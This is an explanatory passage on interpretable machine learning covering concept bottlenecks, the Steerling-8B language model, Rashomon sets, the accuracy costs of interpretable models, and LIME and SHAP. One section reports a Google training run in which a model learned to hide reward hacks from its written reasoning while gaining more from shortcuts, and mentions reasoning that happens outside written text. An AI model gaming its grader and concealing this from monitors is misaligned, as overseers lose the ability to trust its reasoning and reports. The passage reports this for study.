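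The simplest remedy is to round every value to yes or no before the second step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this ad hoc. In the extreme example, rounding removes the leakage completely, because 0.9 and 0.8 both become "yes". But it also discards real doubt about a faint spur. Accuracy may also fall if the list of concepts leaves out something important, because the leaked information was making up for the gap.

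### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A short list of concepts may be enough for a model that assesses knees, but a language model has to write about many subjects. Guide Labs, an AI company, tackled this problem with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Madsen and colleagues described it in August 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, from the same month, calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

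No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company generated one automatically. A language model from another company attached short tags to 44 million passages of web text, scientific writing, mathematics and code. After removing duplicates, the developers had 14 million tags, such as "missing pet incident" and "missing dog". A program grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, used the language model to name the rest and merged near-duplicates. With some extra labels for tone and other attributes, this produced 33,732 concepts, of which 38 percent concern science and 8 percent medicine. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text with these concepts.

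A language model writes by giving each possible token (a word or part of a word) a score and choosing among those with high scores. An ordinary model calculates the scores from a long list of numbers, h, that represents the context and that nobody can read. Steerling splits this list into three:

h = k + u + ε

The part k adds up the named concepts. Each has its own list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how strongly the concept is present. The part u does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training. The remainder, ε, is everything else. To score a token y, the model multiplies h by a fixed list of weights for that token, Wᵧ, so the score splits in the same way:

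score of y = k·Wᵧ + u·Wᵧ + ε·Wᵧ

In a made-up example, the token "aspirin" gets 1.8 from "pain relief", 0.9 from "headache disorders", 0.4 from a tone label, 2.6 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 6.2. The breakdown is exact. An additive model breaks down a patient's risk in the same way.

Exactness is easy to achieve, however, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up even if the names were random. Madsen and colleagues recognize that the breakdown would be exact but uninformative if ε made up most of h. They therefore added losses that train the model to match the concept labels, capture the rest of h in the unnamed concepts, and keep named and unnamed concepts from overlapping. To limit leakage, they also replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones at least half the time during the main training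 run.

Steerling can also trace an output to words in the prompt. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling works on blocks of 64 tokens at a time and was trained to fill in masked ones, so a mask is a familiar stand-in for a missing word. A program can estimate a word's influence by moving step by step from the mask to the word and adding up the changes in the output's score. Post-hoc attribution methods often have to use a blank input that wasn't in the model's training data, so their results may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

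To connect an output to the training data, a program searches an index of about 11 billion passages and retrieves the most similar ones. A user can then look up their sources. Madsen and colleagues say that similarity doesn't show that a passage caused the output, and they call the method a proxy for influence.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure the layer's overhead, Madsen and colleagues trained families of smaller models with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of computation. They report a small overhead that stayed fixed as scale increased, partly because the list of concepts stays the same length. The layer takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models, which have 10 million parameters outside it, but only 4 percent in Steerling. All four of their interpretability measures also improved as computation increased.

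Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. In a smaller but more informative test, the developers removed the remainder, so that every prediction had to go through named and unnamed concepts. The model lost so much ability that they decided to keep the remainder. Steerling's scores therefore depend on leaving its predictions partly unexplained.

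Steerling is also small. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Steerling. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, 500 times the 7.6 × 10²² used for Steerling. The scaling result would have to hold over almost three more orders of magnitude to reach even that older model. The trend is encouraging, but a wide range of curves fits the data.

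### Whether people understand the breakdown

Language models are good at producing names that sound right, so Guide Labs ran a human study of its concepts. For each of 100 concepts, nine people between them looked at the words most typical of passages with that label. The program ranked the words by how much more often they appear with the concept than in general:

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

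A word has a lift of 20 if it makes up 2 percent of the words in passages about a concept and 0.1 percent of all words. The participants suggested a name and rated how clearly the words pointed to a single concept. They recognized a concept in 55 percent of responses, were unsure in 27 percent, and found the words incoherent in 17 percent.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The machine-made names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. In this small sample, the machine-made names were at least as good as the human ones.

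The study tested whether the names fit passages in the training text. It did not test whether people could use Steerling's explanations, for example to predict an output or find the cause of an error. A language model, rather than people, judged the lists of numbers that Steerling itself uses for each concept. It compared each name with the tokens the concept promotes most and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5. The training labels also vary in quality. In another automatic check, the smaller model's labels scored an average of 2.94 out of 5 for relevance to new passages.

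An exact breakdown can mislead even if the concept names sound right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Even with the correct figure for how much "sports" added to a token's score, a reader would have a false idea of why. This is another case of leakage, which exact arithmetic doesn't remove. The breakdown also starts from the strength of each concept, without showing how the many layers below computed it.

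A large share of the concepts may have no name. The paper reports that concepts account for about 88 percent of the size of the scores, but that figure combines named and unnamed concepts. In the aspirin example, the equivalent figure would be 92 percent, even though named concepts supply only half of the score.

### Trying to correct the model through its concepts

If the concepts drive the output, changing a concept should change the output in the expected way. Madsen and colleagues tested this on a late version from the main training run by pushing the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts and having a language model grade the results from 0 to 2. This method expressed the target concepts more strongly than naming them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however hard the developers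 pushed. They concluded that the model needed training on such changes, and added a phase for this to later training.

An outside test in March 2026 was more discouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a released version of Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it detected emergencies and other hazards. It detected 47 of the 132 hazardous cases written by a physician. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set them to various levels.

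Surprisingly, the best result came from switching the hazard concepts off. This corrected 17 of the missed cases but spoiled 25 of the correct ones, leaving the model right in 39 cases instead of 47. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Setting the hazard concepts to levels typical of correctly recognized hazards corrected 19 and spoiled 24.

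One possible reason is that the unnamed concepts and the remainder also carry information about hazards, so changing 20 named concepts doesn't control the answer. The test was also imperfect, since it counted a hazard as recognized if the response contained words from a fixed list. Still, the result suggests that people may not be able to correct Steerling the way the radiologist corrected the knee model, whose output depends entirely on three concepts.

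### Written reasoning is not an interpretable model

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easier to read than a list of concepts, and it can influence the answer because each written step becomes part of the input for the next. But an opaque network produces the text, and nothing in the design ensures that it includes everything that affected the answer, or that the written steps had a significant effect.

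Google described a case of this in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for "reward hacks", which are ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The penalty taught the model to mention its reward hacks less often, and the share that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

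*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a more detailed passage from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

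Even at the end of that run, the reasoning revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it is worth reading as evidence. Google cites the episode to explain why it avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. But for a person affected by a decision, what the reasoning omits matters more. If a language model refuses a loan and its reasoning never mentions the applicant's neighbourhood, she can't conclude that the neighbourhood had no effect.

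Some reasoning may not appear in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which would let it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts.

### Letting a language model read and a rule decide

A mixed design uses a language model to extract facts from documents and a readable rule to make a decision from those facts. This reverses the division of labour in CLIPPER, where a language model writes the rules and a conventional program applies them.

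Suppose applicants to the small lender send letters and bank statements instead of filling in a form. A language model answers the five questions on the lender's card, such as whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and copies the sentence or bank entry that supports each answer. An ordinary program then adds up the points and compares the total with the cut-off. The applicant can still check the points by hand, and she can also compare each answer with her own documents.

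This is a strict form of concept bottleneck. The answers are yes or no, so they can't carry the extra information that decimals could, and the rule has no other access to the documents. If the applicant corrects an answer, the total always changes by the number of points the card lists for that question.

The opacity remains in the extraction. Nobody can follow how the language model read the letter, and it could take "the bank has withdrawn its report of a missed payment" as evidence of a missed payment. Small error rates also add up. If the model gets each of the five facts right 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the share of applicants with no errors on their card is

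0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

About one applicant in seven would have at least one wrong answer, though not every wrong answer would change the decision. People make such errors too, as the prison employee did on Rodríguez's questionnaire.

A copied sentence helps people find errors of this kind, but it doesn't help when the model overlooks something. If the model misses the page showing an applicant's six years with the same employer, there is no sentence to question, and she does not get the point for it. The lender should therefore show her the answer to every question, including those answered "no".

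How much of the system stays opaque depends on the choice of questions. "Does the applicant seem reliable?" also has a yes-or-no answer, but a language model could base it on her spelling, name or address, and that hidden judgement would then count as points on the scorecard. A question is safer if two people with the same documents would nearly always agree on the answer. Even then, the model may make more mistakes with letters written in a second language or an unusual format. The lender can check for this by having staff answer the same questions for a sample of applicants and comparing the model's error rates between groups.

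Narrow questions also leave out relevant information. If an applicant explains that she missed a payment because she was in hospital, the card will still give her 3 points. A language model that made the whole decision could take her explanation into account, which is an advantage of the opaque design, although nobody could be sure how much it had affected the decision. The lender could instead add a question about illness to the card, or let a member of staff read the letter and make an exception.

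## Measuring how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

A lender that asks only five questions ignores everything else in an applicant's letter. This makes its predictions less accurate only if that information would have helped predict repayment. When the data are tables of meaningful facts, extra complexity often adds little. A short rule list predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, and additive models came close to neural networks on the pneumonia records. The loss can be larger with language, as Steerling's developers found when they removed the part of the model that its concepts don't explain.

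### Many models can be about equally good

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and several universities held a competition to explain black boxes that predict loan defaults. The organizers believed that no interpretable model could predict these defaults accurately. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compare several models on the competition's data, which describe each borrower with 23 features:

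| Model | Average test AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.789 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.806 |

The additive risk model is interpretable. The results varied by about 0.02 to 0.03 between test sets, so the order of the top four models means little. GOSDT, which finds optimal decision trees, produced a seven-leaf tree that was right in about 72 percent of test cases, as often as the boosted trees and the neural network.

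The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one:

R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here F is the class of models, such as all trees with up to five levels of questions. L(f) is the share of training cases that f gets wrong, f* is the model in F with the fewest errors, and θ (theta) is the extra error the developer will tolerate. If the best tree gets 30 percent of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree in F that gets at most 31 percent wrong.

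If F includes only short trees, the Rashomon set may be large even though every tree in it is much less accurate than a neural network. To show that an interpretable model gives up little accuracy, researchers have to find one in the Rashomon set of a class that also includes black-box models.

Rudin and her co-authors argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose every complicated model in F is close to a simple one, meaning that the two make similar predictions. Shallow trees, for example, can often approximate deeper ones. A Rashomon set large enough to contain a good complicated model and every model close to it must then also contain the simple one. The argument fails if no simple model is close to the good ones, as may be true for tasks like recognizing faces from pixels.

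### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

An outcome is noisy if the features don't fully determine it. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses her job. Clerical errors add more noise. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues in four steps that noise leads developers to simple models and leaves them many good ones to choose from.

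**Noise makes errors more variable.** Suppose a model gets 10 percent of cases wrong, and then chance reverses 20 percent of the outcomes. The model is now wrong when it was right and the outcome flipped, or when it was wrong and the outcome didn't flip:

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

For a model with error rate e, the variance of the error on a single case is e(1 − e). It rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

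**More variable errors make training results less reliable.** With n training cases and M models in the Rashomon set, the following limit applies to all M models at once with probability 1 − δ:

error on new cases − error in training ≤ (2/3n) × ln(M/δ) + √((2σ²/n) × ln(M/δ))

σ² is the largest variance of any model in the set. Strictly, M counts the models that are nearly the best on new cases, not on the training cases. With 1,000 training cases, a million models and δ at 0.05, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from about 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. A model that does very well in training may then do much worse on new people.

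A careful developer who notices that flexible models perform worse than expected on held-out cases switches to a simpler class of models. Semenova and her co-authors simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets, reversing outcomes at random, and using a standard test procedure to choose the depth of a decision tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the chosen tree was.

Simpler classes of models contain a larger share of good models. Each extra level of questions in a decision tree multiplies the number of possible trees, and the number of bad trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. The researchers calculated the share of good models for 19 datasets, using trees with one to seven levels and linear models with one to four features, and found that it fell as the models became more complex. When a large share of a simple class is good, the developer has a fair chance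 of finding an even simpler model that is nearly as accurate.

### What the noise argument assumes

Semenova and colleagues prove some of these steps only for particular cases. Their proof about trees, for instance, assumes that every leaf of a good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, and that some of the features are nearly useless. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments. Their argument therefore suggests that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist, but doesn't guarantee it.

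It also depends on the amount of data. In the formula above, n is in the denominator, so a large dataset can offset the noise. With a million training cases instead of 1,000, the limit of 9.2 points falls to about a quarter of a point. A developer with that much data can safely use a complicated model, which may predict better than any simple one if the real pattern is complicated.

The argument has little bearing on tasks with almost no noise. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of object recognition, where a photograph of a chair is always a photograph of a chair. Complex neural networks dominate work on images and language, and she attributes this to the lack of noise. Most predictions about whether a person will repay a loan, reoffend or fall ill are noisy.

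Copying a black box is also a task without noise, because the simple model learns from the black box's outputs instead of real outcomes, and a formula determines those outputs exactly. The copy must reproduce every twist in that formula, including those the black box learned from chance patterns. Rudin and her co-authors therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in copying a fixed model, even if there is none in predicting real outcomes. If a short tree matches a lender's black box in only 85 percent of cases, that is a good reason to distrust the tree as an explanation, but it is not evidence that a short tree trained on actual repayments would predict them less accurately than the black box.

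### Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person

The models in a Rashomon set make about the same number of errors, but not necessarily about the same people. With yes-or-no predictions, Semenova and her co-authors prove a limit on how much the models can disagree. If the best model's error rate is L, the average share of cases on which their predictions differ is at most

2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ

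With θ at 0.01, the limit on disagreement between models is 13 percent when the best model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and 45 percent when it is wrong in 30 percent. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but noise allows for conflicting models as well as simple ones.

The models may also rely on different facts about a borrower. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time in the FICO data and measured how much each model's loss increased. The boosted trees relied most on a risk estimate from an outside company, and scrambling it raised their loss by 18 percent. Logistic regression relied most on the share of available credit a borrower was using, and scrambling that raised its loss by 23 percent. The additive risk model hardly used either feature and relied more on recent applications for credit (8 percent). Three models with about the same accuracy could therefore give a refused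 borrower three different reasons.

This weakens a common defence of automated decisions. A lender can't justify refusing an applicant on grounds of accuracy if an equally accurate model would have approved her loan. The lender chose between the models, perhaps without knowing it, and she can reasonably ask why it chose the one that led to her refusal. Opaque models can disagree in this way too. In work that Rudin and her co-authors cite, changing only the random starting point of training altered how medical imaging models behaved.

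Developers can measure the disagreement before they choose a model. The program TreeFARMS finds every short decision tree that is nearly as good as the best one, and another program, TimberTrek, lets people browse the results, such as 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data. A court could use such a list to choose a tree that avoids a doubtful feature, or to identify defendants whose prediction depends on which tree it chooses.

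### Additive models against neural networks

The theory predicts that interpretable models will often do well on noisy tables of data, but only experiments can show how often. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviewed 143 published papers that tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 real datasets. According to the papers, the neural network was better on 27 percent of the datasets, the additive model was better on 19 percent, and the two were equal on 9 percent. The papers gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they focused mainly on another model.

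The reviewers then compared the reported error measures directly and found that neither neural networks nor additive models did consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, which is consistent with the noise argument, but this advantage shrank over time. In the papers that reported AUCs, neural networks did slightly better on large datasets until about 2015, and additive models did better on small ones until about 2017. In later papers neither difference was statistically significant.

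Most of these comparisons were fairly easy tests. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven features. Where the papers gave details, 70 percent of the neural networks had only one hidden layer, and the median network had just 21 parameters outside its input layer. Only 25 of the datasets came from health research. The results also depended heavily on which paper they came from. In the AUC comparisons, differences between papers accounted for 97 percent of the variation that remained after the reviewers allowed for dataset size, subject and similar characteristics. Doohan and colleagues suspect that unreported choices, such as how each team prepared its data and tuned its models, explain these differences.

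*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) did find that interpretable models were less accurate. The paper is mainly about post-hoc explanations, but it also reports results for models trained directly on the outcomes. The average AUC was 0.917 for four kinds of black box, 0.900 for an additive model with no terms for pairs of features, and 0.883 for a linear model. Given one positive and one negative case, the additive model therefore ranked them in the wrong order 10 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for the black boxes.

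The difference is small but probably real, because repeated splits of the data gave very similar averages. It could be larger or smaller on other datasets. The eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes are familiar benchmarks with 270 to 5,404 cases, and some of the tasks, such as detecting spam, have little noise. Adding pairs of features to the interpretable model might have closed part of the gap. But 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, and a developer would use whichever was best for the task.

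### The challenge from tabular foundation models

Most of the evidence that interpretable models give up little accuracy comes from comparisons with older black boxes. Researchers have since developed tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks like TabPFN. A user gives the network a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with the new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training. The prediction for a new case can therefore depend on every past case in the table and on the network's millions of parameters, which makes these models especially hard to follow.

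Tabular foundation models predict very well. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compared 11 of them with older methods on 160 classification tasks. All 11 had a better average rank for accuracy than XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees), a modern neural network called RealMLP and a statistical method based on sums of trees. The ranking among the foundation models changed from one collection of datasets to another. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences are, since a model can come first on every dataset by a tenth of a point.

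*Beyond IID* (2026) presents a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes harder conditions. Three tabular foundation models led on small datasets and on those where the test cases were a random sample of the whole. They did worse than boosted trees and conventional neural networks on very large datasets and on grouped data, where the test cases come from groups absent from training, as when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere.

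Neither benchmark measures how much accuracy a good interpretable model would lose. Zhao and her co-authors tested none, and the only clearly interpretable model in *Beyond IID* is linear or logistic regression, which can't represent a risk that rises and then levels off. The most direct evidence is HingeEBM's near-tie with TabPFN in the Microsoft experiment, but HingeEBM doesn't predict with the equation it prints. Tabular foundation models are strongest on small datasets, where additive models used to have an advantage, so the claim that an interpretable model loses no accuracy on such data now needs to be backed by a test of an additive model against a tabular foundation model.

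### Finding where the cost falls

An average accuracy loss of one or two points may be spread evenly or concentrated in a few difficult cases. An October 2026 study of kidney transplants shows how to find out which. Almost 30 percent of the kidneys that American surgeons remove from dead donors never reach a patient, mainly because it is difficult to find someone who will accept them. Staff normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can go out of order to find a taker sooner, but then they pass over higher-priority patients.

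Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to predict which kidneys would find a taker within the first 100 offers. They counted a cost of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and 0.5 for needlessly taking one out of it. If p is the chance that someone accepts within 100 offers, the expected costs are

stay in sequence: 1 − p

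leave the sequence: 0.5 × p

These are equal when p is 2/3, so a kidney should leave the sequence only if its chance is lower than that.

The system uses a decision tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest. For each leaf and each rule, the researchers calculated a 99 percent confidence interval for p. A model makes a recommendation only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. If both models make the same recommendation, or only one makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If the two conflict or neither makes a recommendation, it passes the case on. In the study, XGBoost decided these cases, though in practice a person could.

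| Kidneys | Share of test cases | Interpretable models right | XGBoost right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rules agree | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree recommends | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rules recommend | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

Overall, the system was right on about 80.2 percent of the 21,574 test kidneys and XGBoost on about 81.5 percent. The system's figure includes XGBoost's decisions on the deferred cases. Without those cases, the figures are about 80.9 and 82.3 percent, so the gap hardly changes.

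The system's average cost was 9.1 percent higher than XGBoost's. About two-thirds of the increase came from the 14.2 percent of kidneys for which only one of the interpretable models made a recommendation. If the system had also deferred those kidneys to XGBoost, it would have been only about 0.3 points less accurate than XGBoost overall, and interpretable rules would still have decided nearly four cases in five. If people reviewed the deferred cases instead, they would have to examine one kidney in five while the organs deteriorated.

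The loss also looks different when counted in kidneys. The test data included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that were discarded. The interpretable system would have marked 1,920 of them for faster placement, and XGBoost 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the 159 extra kidneys would have reached a patient, but missed transplants are the kind of harm behind London's case for accuracy.

### Testing whether the loss is acceptable

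An organization that is choosing between two models should test both on the same held-out cases. Suppose it has 2,000 of them, and the opaque model is right in 81 percent and the interpretable one in 80 percent. The results break down as follows:

| | Interpretable model right | Interpretable model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque model right** | 1,550 | 70 |
| **Opaque model wrong** | 50 | 330 |

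Only the 120 cases that exactly one model got right help to separate them. The gap is (70 − 50) / 2,000, or 1 percentage point. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary between samples of this size, is

√(70 + 50 − (70 − 50)² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.0055

or 0.55 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap, from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. Testing the models on two separate samples of 2,000 people would have given a standard error of about 1.25 points, because differences between the samples would have added to the uncertainty.

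The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual level. This does not show that the models are equally accurate, because the data are also consistent with a loss of 2 points, and the most likely loss is still 1 point. A smaller test would widen the interval. With 200 cases and the same proportions, it would run from about −2.4 to 4.4 points. If "no significant difference" were enough to establish equal accuracy, a company could make almost any model pass by testing it on very few people.

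It is better to decide in advance on the largest loss the organization would accept, and to adopt the interpretable model only if the whole interval lies below that limit. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it, for instance, to check that a safer drug is not much less effective than the standard one. With a limit of 3 points, the interpretable model passes. With a limit of 2 points it narrowly fails, but this doesn't show that the loss is greater than 2 points, and the organization needs more data. If the true gap is 1 point and the models continue to disagree about 6 percent of people, it would need about 4,700 cases for an 80 percent chance of passing at the 2-point limit.

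How much accuracy loss an organization accepts should depend on what the errors do to people and what the organization gets in return. A loss of 2 percentage points means 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000. Suppose a lender's past audits show that when applicants can check their own scorecards, they correct mistakes that would have changed 20 decisions per 1,000. The lender could then accept a loss of up to 2 points without making more wrong decisions overall. If applicants rarely check their scorecards, the lender has to justify the loss on other grounds, such as applicants' right to challenge the rule.

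The lender must set the limit before it sees the results, since anyone who knows that the interval ends at 2.1 can set the limit at 2.5. It should count refusals of reliable borrowers separately from loans to people who default, because the two errors harm different people. It should also check whether the 70 cases that only the opaque model got right come mostly from one group, because an average loss of 1 point could be a loss of 10 points for a tenth of the applicants and nothing for the rest.

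### How comparisons mislead

Published comparisons often pair a carefully tuned model with a neglected one. Many papers represent interpretable models with CART, the greedy tree program from the 1980s. Rudin and her co-authors report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even when researchers run it many times on different samples. A black box that beats CART may therefore have no advantage over a modern optimal tree. Comparisons can also favor the interpretable model. Many of the neural networks in the review were tiny, and the additive model at the top of the FICO table was designed for lending data by a team that included Rudin.

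*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) has several of these problems. It presents a neural network that makes predictions from internal features, which a separate program describes with short rules. The network was about as accurate as black boxes on most of seven standard datasets. But Elhadri and colleagues took the scores for the latest neural networks from other papers, which had divided the data differently. The only other interpretable models they tested were logistic regression and ordinary decision trees. The word "interpretable" also overstates how easy the network is to understand. On a forest-cover dataset, predictions used 115 features on average, and the rules for a feature usually describe only some of the cases that activate it.

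Old benchmarks are another problem. Researchers have tuned methods on the same few datasets for years, and many of those datasets don't represent a real decision. *Beyond IID* examined 1,128 datasets for its benchmark and kept about one in eight, rejecting most of the others because they were duplicates, were unrealistic or hadn't been collected for prediction. Rudin recalls that papers used to be full of tiny accuracy gains that everyone found a bit suspect, because preparing the data slightly differently could produce them.

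Even a good dataset gives misleading results if the test doesn't resemble the model's actual use. *Beyond IID* describes two people working with the same bank records. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so she can test her model on a random sample of them. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. With a random sample, his model could learn from events that came after the ones it was predicting, and its results would look too good. A flexible model may gain more from this mistake than a simple one, which would overstate how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up.

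### The cost of expert time

An interpretable model can also take more resources to build, mainly people's time. According to Rudin and her co-authors, users are rarely satisfied with the first one they see, because they can see its flaws. Users of a black box may skip the work of examining and correcting it only because its flaws are hidden. Each correction to an interpretable model used to require setting up and solving a new problem. Programs like TreeFARMS reduce this work by finding all the good models in advance, but someone who knows the subject still has to examine them.

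Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, suggest an easy way to decide whether to search for an accurate interpretable model. The developer first runs several different standard methods. If they all predict about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set (the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is probably large, and it probably includes an interpretable model. If one complicated method predicts clearly better than the rest, choosing an interpretable model is more likely to mean a real loss of accuracy. In either case, the developer learns what accuracy the interpretable model has to match.

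Experts who can read a model can also help improve its predictions. From 2007 Rudin worked on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using repair notes typed by dispatchers and records of cables dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and define the problem better, which made the predictions more accurate. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit, because both models use the data as they are.

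AI may reduce the work of the review. Pollack and her co-authors asked an AI agent to compare the 113 rules behind their kidney recommendations with medical research. It proposed keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, and recent studies suggest that kidneys from these donors can do well after transplant. The recommendation system had learned from what transplant teams accepted in the past, so predicting their decisions on these kidneys more accurately might only repeat an outdated habit. The agent chose both the research and the criteria, so doctors would have to check its proposals, but they would be checking 113 rules instead of more than 21,000 kidneys.

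Much of this expense is fixed, while an accuracy loss recurs with every decision. If a bank spends an extra $60,000 to build and review an interpretable model and uses it for 100,000 decisions, the extra cost is 60 cents per decision. For a small lender with 500 applicants, it is $120 per decision. Small organizations could share a published scorecard instead of building their own, but each would still have to test it on its own cases.

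## Testing explanations of a model that stays opaque

An organization may decide that an interpretable model costs too much or loses too much accuracy, and instead keep its black box and attach a post-hoc explanation to each output. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, give each feature an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to an output. They produce attributions for any model the organization can run, even if the attributions describe it poorly, so the organization needs to test them before giving them to anyone as reasons.

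### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME, short for "Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations", comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It relies on the fact that a short stretch of a complicated curve is often nearly straight. Even if no weighted sum could imitate a black box everywhere, one may imitate it well for cases close to a particular applicant. The program works in four steps:

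1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's case by changing some of the features at random.
2. It runs the black box, f, on every copy.
3. It gives each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original case x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
4. It fits a weighted sum, g, to the black box's outputs, so that close copies count most. The weights in g are the explanation.

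The fourth step minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than ten features. The developer chooses σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has a weight of only 0.02.

Explanations like these can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom ten trusted the classifier and 12 suspected that it relied on snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In another test, a classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of held-out messages from online forums on Christianity and atheism, but was right only 57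 percent of the time on ordinary websites about the same subjects. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting".

A developer looking for faults can examine many explanations and learn something even if some are wrong, but a person who has been refused a loan gets only one and needs it to be right.

### SHAP: an average over all orders

SHAP adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee applied it to a model's input features in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The calculation starts from the model's average output for a comparison population. It then fills in the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the average. Because the changes depend on the order, SHAP averages them over every possible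 order.

Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the comparison population. With p features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

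The attributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of dividing the output among the features has this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not settle how to define v, however, and that choice matters a great deal. Twenty features form over a million sets, so programs usually estimate the attributions from a random sample of sets, although a fast exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

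### A refusal that needs two facts

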